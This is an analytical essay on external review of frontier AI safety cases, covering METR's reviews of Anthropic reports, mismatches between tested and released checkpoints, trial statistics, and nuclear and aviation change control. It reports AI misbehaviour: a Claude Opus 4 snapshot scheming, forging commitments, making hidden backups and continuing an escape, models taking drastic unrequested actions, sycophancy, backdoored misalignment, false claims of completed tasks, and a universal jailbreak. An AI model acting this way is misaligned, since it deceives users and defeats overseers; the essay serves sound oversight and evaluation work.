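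According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Anyone who quoted METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 without the model and date would have misled their readers, though the new estimate does not show that METR was wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside four companies, puts the period assessed, 16 February to 16 March, at the top.

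### The pilot and the review of automated research

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's pilot report left a less detailed record. METR officially began work on 20 August 2025, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers only the last draft, which METR received on 26 October. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more issues than the difference between the two totals. Readers cannot tell what most of the resolved issues were.

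The pilot also showed why questioning a developer before its report is final can be useful. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalized the model for revealing misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. Such training could teach a model to conceal those thoughts, which would make its reasoning less useful to monitors. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

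METR had limited means of checking such answers. It arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had completed only one interview when it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

In May 2026 METR published two more reviews, both of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 employees that METR had criticized in March. Five employees had originally answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or was likely to within three months with better supporting software. METR had written at the time that all five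 changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and had rated its concerns about the survey as minor.

METR then looked at the survey more closely. Anthropic told it that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question, so it was inaccurate to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. In its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR treated the coarse answer options as a significant issue. The survey had not changed since March, but METR now had the questions and more detail about the answers. A satisfactory rating in a broad review may therefore mean only that the reviewer has not yet examined that piece of evidence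 in depth.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but probably would have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating research in an important field.

METR's rating scale obscures the difference between agreeing with a conclusion and finding that the safety case supports it. METR rates an issue critical only if it makes METR disagree with the conclusion, so a poor argument can avoid that rating when other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. The judgement that matters for a release decision is whether the safety case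 supports the conclusion. Reviewers should therefore report this separately from whether they agree with the conclusion.

In the updated review, METR also removed one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Relying on expected corrections is reasonable when they are small and any reader can check them. It would be much riskier if the developer had promised a new safeguard or an experiment with an unknown result.

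| Report reviewed | Text that METR judged | Record of dropped issues | What would lead to another review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Last draft only, 26 October | Mostly totals | None stated |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Drafts of 11 February and 3 March | Full list | Changes to the public text that materially affect METR's opinion |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Report as it stood on 27 April, then with expected corrections | Full list | Changes to the public text that materially affect METR's opinion |

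### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, after all of these reviews. In it, the company says it will work towards regular external review of its risk reports. It commits to a full review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

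The rules on timing mostly concern a finished report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and then send it to the board and the trust. Anthropic has one week from then to send the report to external reviewers, who have 30 days from the day they receive it to comment. The company will usually also seek comments from trusted outsiders during drafting, but it treats these as feedback, not external review. No rule covers what happens if Anthropic revises the report during the 30 days, and nobody is required to review the revised text.

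Another rule makes it difficult to complete a review before publication. A risk report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a "coverage date", and the company must publish the report within 30 days of that date. If reviewers receive a complete report five days after the coverage date and take their full 30 days, they finish on day 35, five days after the publication deadline. They would have to work faster, start from an incomplete draft, or finish after the report is public. Anthropic also aims to finish external reviews before the board's own, which would make this conflict harder to avoid.

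The rules give reviewers generous access to the text. Anthropic may withhold passages only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because they are sensitive. At least one reviewer must see each section, but Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers. That could be a problem where one part of the argument depends on another. For example, someone who reads only about the safeguards cannot judge whether they are strong enough for the capabilities described elsewhere. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering questions, but the external review rules give reviewers no right to interview staff, see raw data or test the model.

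A reviewer must say whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. The reviewer must also assess the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, whether they balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether they matter to any of the disagreements. METR's reviews of the two sabotage reports cover all of these topics.

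The policy does not require reviewers to identify the version they read, list unfinished sections, describe expected changes or say what would make them reconsider their conclusion. This information matters less for an approved report than for a draft, but even a published report can change, as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report did. METR included most of this information voluntarily, but another reviewer could leave it out under the same policy.

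Reviewers under the policy have more freedom to publish than METR had. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. For METR's reviews in 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. It did not, and the only change METR reported was rewording the description of one minor issue, which had revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

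### Whether comments on drafts make the reviewer a co-author

A useful comment usually changes the draft, so the reviewer may end up judging their own work. METR's change of mind about Claim 1 is open to this criticism, because METR objected to an argument, Anthropic changed it, and METR then said it was satisfied. A developer could also learn from such exchanges how to satisfy a particular reviewer without making the system any safer. Reviewers who have spent weeks improving a text may also be reluctant to reject it.

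METR sometimes did more than raise objections. Before the official review of the pilot began, a few METR staff members had commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts. During that review, METR recommended that Anthropic summarize some redacted information about how its models differed, and the final report included more detail as a result.

Separate, dated reviews address much of the criticism. The review of the February text judged the argument before METR's written objections had influenced it, so anyone who thinks METR was too easily satisfied in March can use that review instead. METR also listed each issue it had dropped, usually with the passage from the report that had prompted it, so readers can check whether the revised passage answers the objection. They can't do this with the pilot review, which gives totals instead.

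The separation was incomplete, since METR had already downgraded or dropped some issues in the February review because of private correspondence. METR's lists also record which objections it dropped, but not what Anthropic wrote in response. For that, readers need a record of changes from the developer. Anthropic keeps one for its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its test results. The entries for 10 February include a benchmark score corrected from 70.7% to 70.6% and a commitment narrowed from "all future models" to "all future frontier models" above a certain capability. If a safety case had a similar log, readers could compare it with the reviewer's list to see which changes followed an objection and which the reviewer had never discussed.

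A record of changes can't show whether a reviewer softened a criticism to stay on good terms with the developer. The developer's veto over the review probably threatened METR's independence more than commenting on drafts did, because a veto may influence a review even if the developer never uses it.

Forbidding comments on drafts would have drawbacks too. Anthropic discovered its mistake about training pressure because METR asked questions while the report could still be revised. A reviewer who had waited for the final text might have accepted the original answer or found the error too late.

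It therefore makes more sense to limit reviewers to asking questions, requesting evidence and explaining why an argument fails, and to leave repairs to the developer. If a reviewer supplies a missing argument, someone who took no part in the exchange should judge that part of the safety case. Anthropic's policy already allows for more than one external reviewer.

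## When the tested model is not the model released

Even if a reviewer identifies exactly which draft of the safety case they judged, its evidence may describe an earlier version of the model, because the developer has kept changing the model since outsiders tested it.

### When a result carries over

A test of an earlier version supports a claim about the released model only if the changes in between didn't affect what the test measured, and that needs its own evidence. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident after testing that a checkpoint lacks a dangerous ability, and sees a 10% chance that the final weeks of training added it. Their confidence that the released model lacks the ability should be about 0.95 × 0.9, or 86%. Further tests of the old checkpoint could raise this at most to about 90%. To be more confident than that, the reviewer has to learn more about the change or test the new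 version.

Sometimes the nature of the change is enough to rule out a new dangerous capability. For example, a new instruction about the tone of answers won't give a model knowledge of virology. In other cases, a developer can compare the model with a stronger one. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such a comparison works only for capability, because a weaker model may be more inclined to misuse its abilities.

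Capability is what a system can do at full effort. Further training tends to add to it, so an ability that testers saw in an early checkpoint is probably still there at release, but a task the checkpoint failed is much weaker evidence of what the released model can't do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out more capability.

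Settings alone can move a capability result across a threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computing in parallel before it answers, and OpenAI generally treats safety results for one as strong evidence about the other. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The difference did not affect OpenAI's classification, because it was already treating the model as highly capable in biology. But if an inability case had used the expert baseline as its threshold, GPT-5.5 would have passed and GPT-5.5 Pro would have failed.

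Disposition is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A short round of training or a sentence in the system prompt can change it, so results from earlier versions, good or bad, are unreliable evidence about the released one. Safeguard strength is how hard it is to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring. Developers deliberately change these safeguards late in the process, and new attacks can weaken them.

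| Property | What tends to change it | What an earlier result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Further training; more tools, time or computing | The released system can probably do what the earlier version did | Whether it can also do what the earlier version failed to do |
| Disposition | Short rounds of post-training; the wording of the system prompt | The behaviour is possible and worth looking for | How often the released system behaves that way |
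| Safeguard strength | New filters, thresholds or access rules; new attacks | Certain attacks worked, or failed, against certain safeguards | Whether those attacks work now, and whether others do |

Capability testers often prefer a version of the model that will not be released. For some of its tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant without the usual training against harmful requests, so that refusals would not make the model look weaker than it was. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model refused so often on one set of multi-step biology tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. Removing refusals gives better evidence of what a model can do, but no evidence of how well the released system refuses.

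### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it asked Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo reported that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In the most extreme test run, the snapshot forged a legal commitment, made hidden backups of a model and wrote a script to restore its preferred settings. The plan would probably have failed even in Apollo's simple simulation, because the snapshot had set up a scheduled task incorrectly. Apollo judged that the snapshot could not cause catastrophic harm by scheming, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it internally or externally.

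Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour, which it attributed largely to a willingness to follow harmful system prompts. When a system prompt told an early snapshot to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the snapshot would place simulated orders for drugs and stolen identities. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and, because it did not think the omission was the only cause, made several other changes to training.

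The changes had a large effect on some tests. Early snapshots almost always complied when a system prompt asked them to deceive an app's users, for instance by selling sham medical products. The final model's compliance rate was much lower, in line with earlier Claude models. When Anthropic published these findings, it had not rerun Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. Readers therefore had to rely on Anthropic's judgment of the released model, because Apollo's results covered only an unreleased version.

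In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research later compared the two versions on seven tasks. The results only partly support Anthropic's view.

| Instructions to the model | Tasks with less scheming after release | Tasks with more | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the goal above everything else | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| A goal without further encouragement, or no goal at all | 5 | 1 | Rate roughly halved, a significant fall |

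Even after the improvement, the released model schemed more often than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models when it had little or no encouragement. Anthropic had pointed out that most of Apollo's original scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo found no clear improvement when the model had that instruction.

Later training may have made the model less inclined to scheme without making it less able to, which would explain the pattern. Apollo designed the strong instructions to override a model's inclinations and reveal only its ability, but now thinks they measure a mixture of the two, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

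Further training did not remove every fault that Anthropic knew about in Claude Opus 4. If a prompt told the model that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the final model still largely behaved the same way. Anthropic considered the risk tolerable because models rarely started such attempts and its security should stop them. When a developer says it has trained a model further since a bad result, a reviewer still needs to ask about each fault separately.

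Apollo Research is unsure whether its advice against deployment was right. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot or what safeguards would be used with it, and some readers misunderstood the advice after the release. Apollo would now write that the snapshot schemed so often in its tests that ordinary users were likely to encounter some deception. It would recommend that Anthropic investigate the cause and do further safety training before deploying the model. A later reviewer could check advice in this form against the released version.

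Results are harder to compare when the test has to change. Newer models inspected file sizes and dates in Apollo's scenarios and noticed when they were implausible, so Apollo had to make the scenarios more realistic. A difference between two results obtained months apart may come partly from changes to the scenarios.

### How small changes alter behaviour

Anthropic found its missing dataset before release, but OpenAI learned of a comparable problem from its users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

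OpenAI reported in May 2025 that its standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own, had combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Repeating every existing test on the final version would not have caught the fault, because none of them measured it.

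Researchers have produced larger shifts on purpose. In a 2025 study of "emergent misalignment", Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

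The team ran control experiments to find the cause of the shift. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. Its other misaligned answers appeared mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

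When the team published the work in *Nature* in January 2026, it reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. All of these researchers chose harmful data deliberately, so their results show that a small amount of training can change a model's disposition, but not how often ordinary post-training does so by accident.

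Some small changes have limited effects. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 occasionally referred to a fictional poultry company from one of Anthropic's own experiments, mostly when a prompt resembled that experiment. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts of the experiment that had ended up in the training data, and concluded that they were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more widely. A small targeted dataset removed most of the problem. Nobody could have predicted from the size of either dataset how far its effects would spread.

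A few words in the system prompt can also change what a model does. Anthropic tested the final Claude Opus 4 in scenarios that gave it a command line and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. When the system prompt included an instruction such as "take initiative", the model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and the police. A test under a more restrained prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave for a customer who writes that instruction.

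### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, twice tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten attempts.

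The main published conditions were the same for each checkpoint, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) each. AISI did not state in either post whether it had used the same agent software (the program that lets the model run commands and keep track of its work), so better software could account for some of the improvement.

Chance could also explain the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine, and in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%, the first checkpoint has three successes or fewer. Including the equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this to about 37%.

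A non-significant difference between two checkpoints does not show that they are equally capable. If the true success rate had risen from 30% to 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per checkpoint would detect the rise at the usual 5% significance level only about 12% of the time. If the older checkpoint succeeded in three of its ten attempts, the newer one would need at least nine successes in ten for the difference to be significant.

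For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, the usual approximation for the number of attempts per checkpoint is:

n ≈ [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.6, p̄ is 0.45 and each checkpoint requires 42 attempts. Fisher's test is more conservative and requires about 49. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 42 attempts could use 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint. Comparing the average number of steps completed would probably give more information per attempt than counting only complete successes.

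Other evidence makes a real improvement likely. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier one had failed to do. Epoch AI, a research organization, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and described the newer version as much stronger. It estimated that the newer version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. AISI's simulations contributed to the index, so the two sets of evidence overlap.

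Epoch AI also found that people had unknowingly compared different versions. Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on 7 April, but AISI's first published results described the earlier checkpoint. AISI's first post gave the model's name and announcement date without identifying the checkpoint. Some commentators concluded that Mythos Preview was no better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the earlier version but not of the one partners were using. AISI has since warned that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of frontier capability.

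The published results for GPT-5.5 also differ. OpenAI reported in April that the model had completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. AISI's May post gives three of ten and doesn't explain the difference. Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.58, so repeated runs of an unchanged system could easily produce both results.

Test results also depend on how many tokens a model may use. When AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time. In the tests of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI reported, AISI allowed 50 million for the same kind of task. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model succeeded every time on the sixth as well. A reviewer who compared a limited test of one checkpoint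 with an unlimited test of the next could mistake the effect of the extra tokens for an improvement in the model.

### Which versions outsiders receive

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published on 23 April 2026, gives the company's own, unusually specific account of what most of the outside testers received.

| Tester | Subject | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological capabilities | Two pre-release checkpoints, with biological content filters off |
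| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Biological and cyber capabilities | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals |
| AISI | Cyber capabilities | A "representative launch checkpoint" and one with reduced refusals |
| AISI | Cyber safeguards | Safeguards that OpenAI then updated; a faulty configuration prevented a final check |
| Apollo Research | Scheming and sabotage | A "representative checkpoint" of the final model |
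| Irregular, a security company | Cyber capabilities | Not specified |

OpenAI does not define "representative" or list the differences between these checkpoints and the released model. That may not matter much for a capability claim if the final changes were small, but Apollo's results also cover dispositions, which small changes can affect a great deal. Apollo found that the checkpoint falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The released model's rate depends on how it differs from the checkpoint.

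The checkpoints SecureBio tested differed "slightly" from the deployed model. SecureBio finished its tests on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the card, and planned to repeat them on the deployed model and report any differences as needed. Retesting is a good way to handle the mismatch, but the results come after the decision to release.

The mismatch was most serious in AISI's test of the safeguards. In six hours of expert work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that obtained forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the launch configuration blocked every verified serious jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns. A safety case can cite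 this as evidence that the safeguards stop known attacks, but it would still lack an outside test of whether AISI's method, or a variation on it, works against the released system.

Practice also varied between companies in the previous year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected information about outside testing for its 2025 index, partly through a survey. OpenAI gave assessors of GPT-5 early checkpoints and final launch candidates. Google provided a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters disabled. Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo pre-release snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compared their initial findings with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final versions.

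xAI answered that it had released the same version of its model that had undergone the final round of safety evaluations. If so, results from that round need no argument about later training. xAI did not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot confirm the answer with them, and a matching model version does not guarantee matching prompts or filters. A match is also no proof of safety. It could mean that the developer had fixed every serious fault before the last round, or that it had left the faults found in that round alone.

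Testers may have more freedom to correct the public record after release. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lets them publish without its approval if they independently test the deployed version of a model. They need approval to publish results from the confidential period before release. The public may therefore learn about a pre-release checkpoint mainly through the developer's summary.

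Research that is not about a particular release can also mix released models with pre-release ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Three were released models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1), and the other was a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 from before its release. Anyone who cites the snapshot's result as evidence about the released Opus 4.5 also needs to argue that the two behave alike.

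METR avoided this problem in its study of AI agents inside four companies by assessing each company over a set period. The companies provided their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and METR intends to repeat such assessments regularly, independently of public releases. This approach suits METR's question of whether agents already working inside the companies could start operating without permission, but the results do not establish that the next model one of those companies releases is safe.

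### How many trials a changed system needs

Tests of safeguards often end with no failures at all, and a reviewer needs to know how much that proves. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials.

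The imaginary filter against chemical-weapons requests had to stop 99% of attempts. If it stops all 300 test attempts, we can be 95% confident that it meets that requirement. If it stops 297, it scores exactly 99%, but at the same confidence level its true failure rate could be as high as about 2.6%. The safety case should therefore specify whether 99% is the required test score or the true rate that the test has to establish.

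If the developer then replaces the filter, the 300 attempts were made on the old one. Unless there is good reason to think the replacement makes no difference, a bound of 1% on the new filter requires another 300 attempts without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000. Suppose testers have run 3,000 attempts on the old filter and 300 on the new one, all without a failure. The new attempts alone support a bound of 1%. Pooling all 3,300 would lower it to about 0.09%, but only by assuming that both filters have the same failure rate.

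The calculation also requires independent trials. A tester who tries 100 prompts 30 times each has run 3,000 trials, but if every repetition of a prompt gives the same result, only 100 are independent, and the upper bound is 3%. Small variations on one jailbreak can cause the same problem.

Even many independent trials cover only the kinds of attempt the tester made. A filter could stop 3,000 ordinary requests and still fail against an expert who had spent an afternoon looking for a weakness. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and then worked on every malicious request AISI tried. If a safeguard has to withstand skilled attackers, the reviewer also needs to know who attacked the new version, how long they had, and whether they could adapt their methods to the change.

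## How nuclear, aviation and medical-device reviewers deal with late changes

When a developer replaces a filter that testers have already attacked 3,000 times, someone has to decide how much testing to repeat and who must review the safety case again. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices have rules for such decisions. The rules require an exact record of what a review covered, control who may change what was reviewed, and call for more scrutiny of changes that could do more harm. The sectors differ in how they establish what a change affects, which largely determines how useful their rules are for AI.

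### Nuclear power: a fixed design and graded modifications

In Great Britain, regulators can assess a new type of nuclear power station before anyone has chosen a site for it, through a process called Generic Design Assessment. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* explains that the agency developed the process with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety. In 2007, ONR first issued guidance for companies submitting designs, and the current edition is its *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024).

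An assessment takes years, and the company's engineers keep working on the design during that time. The company therefore sets a design reference point, a date at which it freezes the design for the assessment. The design reference is the set of documents that describe the design at that point. A master document submission list records which revision of each document the company has submitted to the regulators.

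The company can still change the design after the freeze, but each change has to go through a formal process. Its engineers describe the change, classify it by its importance to safety and identify which parts of the safety case it affects. If the company wants the regulators' conclusion to cover the change, it has to add the change to the design reference in time for them to assess it. Otherwise the change waits for a later stage. When ONR accepts a design, it accepts the recorded version, and a future operator still needs a site licence and further permission before building it.

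Some questions remain open when the generic assessment ends, because the answers depend on the site. The Environment Agency's *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design* describes how the regulators handled them for a Chinese-designed reactor. The assessment documents were to list, for a future licensee, the work it would have to do and the design's requirements and assumptions. The agency also issued a formal "Assessment Finding" that the future operator must develop arrangements for managing all these items. A reviewer can therefore finish with questions still open, as long as they are recorded and someone is responsible for answering them.

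Once a company has a licence, the conditions attached to it govern changes.

| Licence condition | What it requires | Why it matters for a late change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Keeping documents and records | Superseded versions of the safety case remain on file |
| 13 | A nuclear safety committee, with at least one independent member present at each meeting | People outside the licensee's operation can question the change |
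| 14 | Arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases | The change needs a written justification, which others assess |
| 15 | Periodic and systematic review of safety cases | Someone eventually examines many small changes together |
| 20 | Control of design changes during construction | Builders cannot alter the design informally |
| 22 | Control of modifications and experiments on existing plant | The licensee must class each change by its importance to safety |
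| 23 | An adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety | The licensee cannot operate the changed plant on an outdated case |

ONR replaced its main guide to safety cases in June 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). The new guide, *Safety cases*, advises inspectors on what to expect from a "dutyholder", the organization legally responsible for safety. The dutyholder owns the safety case even if contractors wrote it. Similarly, an outside company may do the design work, but ONR expects the licensee to control it through its own "Design Authority".

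Under the guide, a change to the safety case has to go through the dutyholder's change control process, which must ensure that staff revise the documents properly and carry out any resulting changes to operating rules, maintenance and training. For example, engineers might install a pump that needs inspection every three months instead of every six. If they update the safety case but not the maintenance schedule, staff following the schedule will inspect the pump half as often as the safety case requires.

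#### How a licensee classes a change

The class of a change determines how much independent scrutiny it receives. ONR wants licensees to base the class on the potential hazard, including any hazard that poor design or execution of the change would cause, and not on their estimate of the risk.

The difference between risk and potential hazard matters when, for example, engineers replace the software that controls a cooling valve. They may estimate the risk as tiny because they expect the new software to work, but the potential hazard is what would happen if it failed, which could be a loss of cooling. An assessor also needs to check the engineers' risk estimate. If that estimate set the level of scrutiny, an engineer who overlooked a fault would also make others less likely to find it.

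For changes in the higher classes, a licensee's arrangements may require an independent nuclear safety assessment. The assessors must be independent of those who produced the safety case but, unlike an independent reviewer of an AI safety case, they can work for the organization whose case they assess. ONR also scrutinizes modifications and can require the licensee to obtain its consent before starting one or moving on to its next stage.

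ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) says inspectors can recognize a person as independent if that person has no line-management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no previous part in developing the ideas or decisions. The last condition would rule out an assessor who had supplied a missing argument during drafting, at least for that part of the safety case.

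ONR expects those who provide independent challenge to have access to senior management and a way to take concerns to the top of the organization. If necessary, they can advise management to halt an activity. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a voluntary guide from the British nuclear industry, recommends that a company's board or chief executive endorse a written mandate for its oversight team. The mandate should let the team go anywhere, look at anything, and raise concerns outside its own chain of management.

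An assessor may finish reviewing a safety case while it is still being written. ONR's guidance suggests how to treat changes made after that point. The licensee must review and approve the documents before the activity begins, and must put later edits through change control. Correcting a spelling mistake hardly needs another assessment, but raising a temperature limit does. The European nuclear regulators' standards that ONR follows require safety analysis and independent review of any change to operating limits, even a temporary one, so the assessor's agreement to the earlier limit does not cover the new one.

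#### Stages and periodic reviews

ONR expects a safety case to become more complete as a project proceeds. An early case mainly states intentions, claims and principles, while a case for operation needs fully developed arguments and evidence. The dutyholder should have an adequate case for each stage before it begins the next. Before construction, for example, the dutyholder needs confidence that the building's structure will do its job and that the layout will not prevent safe operation. Both are difficult to correct once the concrete has set, whereas staff training can be dealt with later.

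Each safety case should also state the limits of its validity, such as a time period or a set of assumptions. If an assumption affects a later stage, the authors should record it when they first make it. Otherwise a later team may change something without knowing that an earlier argument relied on it.

A nuclear licensee can review each change properly and still miss the combined effect of the changes, so licensees also carry out a periodic safety review, normally at least every ten years. The reviewers check whether the documents still describe the plant and whether the plant meets current standards. They also consider modifications, ageing equipment, and the cumulative impact of changes in staff and organization. If they find a fault serious enough to compromise safety, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the licensee to act immediately, without waiting for the review to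 finish.

A licensee that cannot justify operating a plant until the next review may justify a shorter period, as long as it has a plan for shutting the plant down safely and managing the risks that remain afterwards. Reviewers can therefore approve the plant for less than the full decade instead of closing it at once.

### Aviation: the aircraft tested must match the design

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when it approves an aircraft's design. It cannot test a design directly, so it tests aircraft and parts built to that design. The test results apply to the design only if those aircraft and parts match the drawings.

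Aviation regulators distinguish conformity from compliance. An aircraft conforms if it matches its design, and the design complies if it meets the safety requirements. A wing can match its drawings and still be too weak. But if a test wing doesn't match them, passing a strength test is little evidence that the wing the manufacturer intends to produce is strong enough.

Section 21.33 of the US aviation regulations, available in the eCFR's *Inspection and tests*, puts conformity first. The procedure for an aircraft or part is as follows:

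1. The applicant checks that materials match their specifications, parts match the drawings, and manufacturing and assembly match the processes in the design.
2. It shows that the article passes these checks.
3. It makes no changes between that point and presenting the article to the FAA for testing.
4. The FAA carries out whatever inspections and tests it needs to determine whether the article meets the requirements.

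Under the eCFR's *Statement of conformity* rule, the applicant must also give the FAA a signed statement for each aircraft or part it presents for testing. The statement must confirm that the applicant has followed the procedure in section 21.33, including the ban on changes. Someone at the company is therefore accountable for whether the article matches the documents that describe it.

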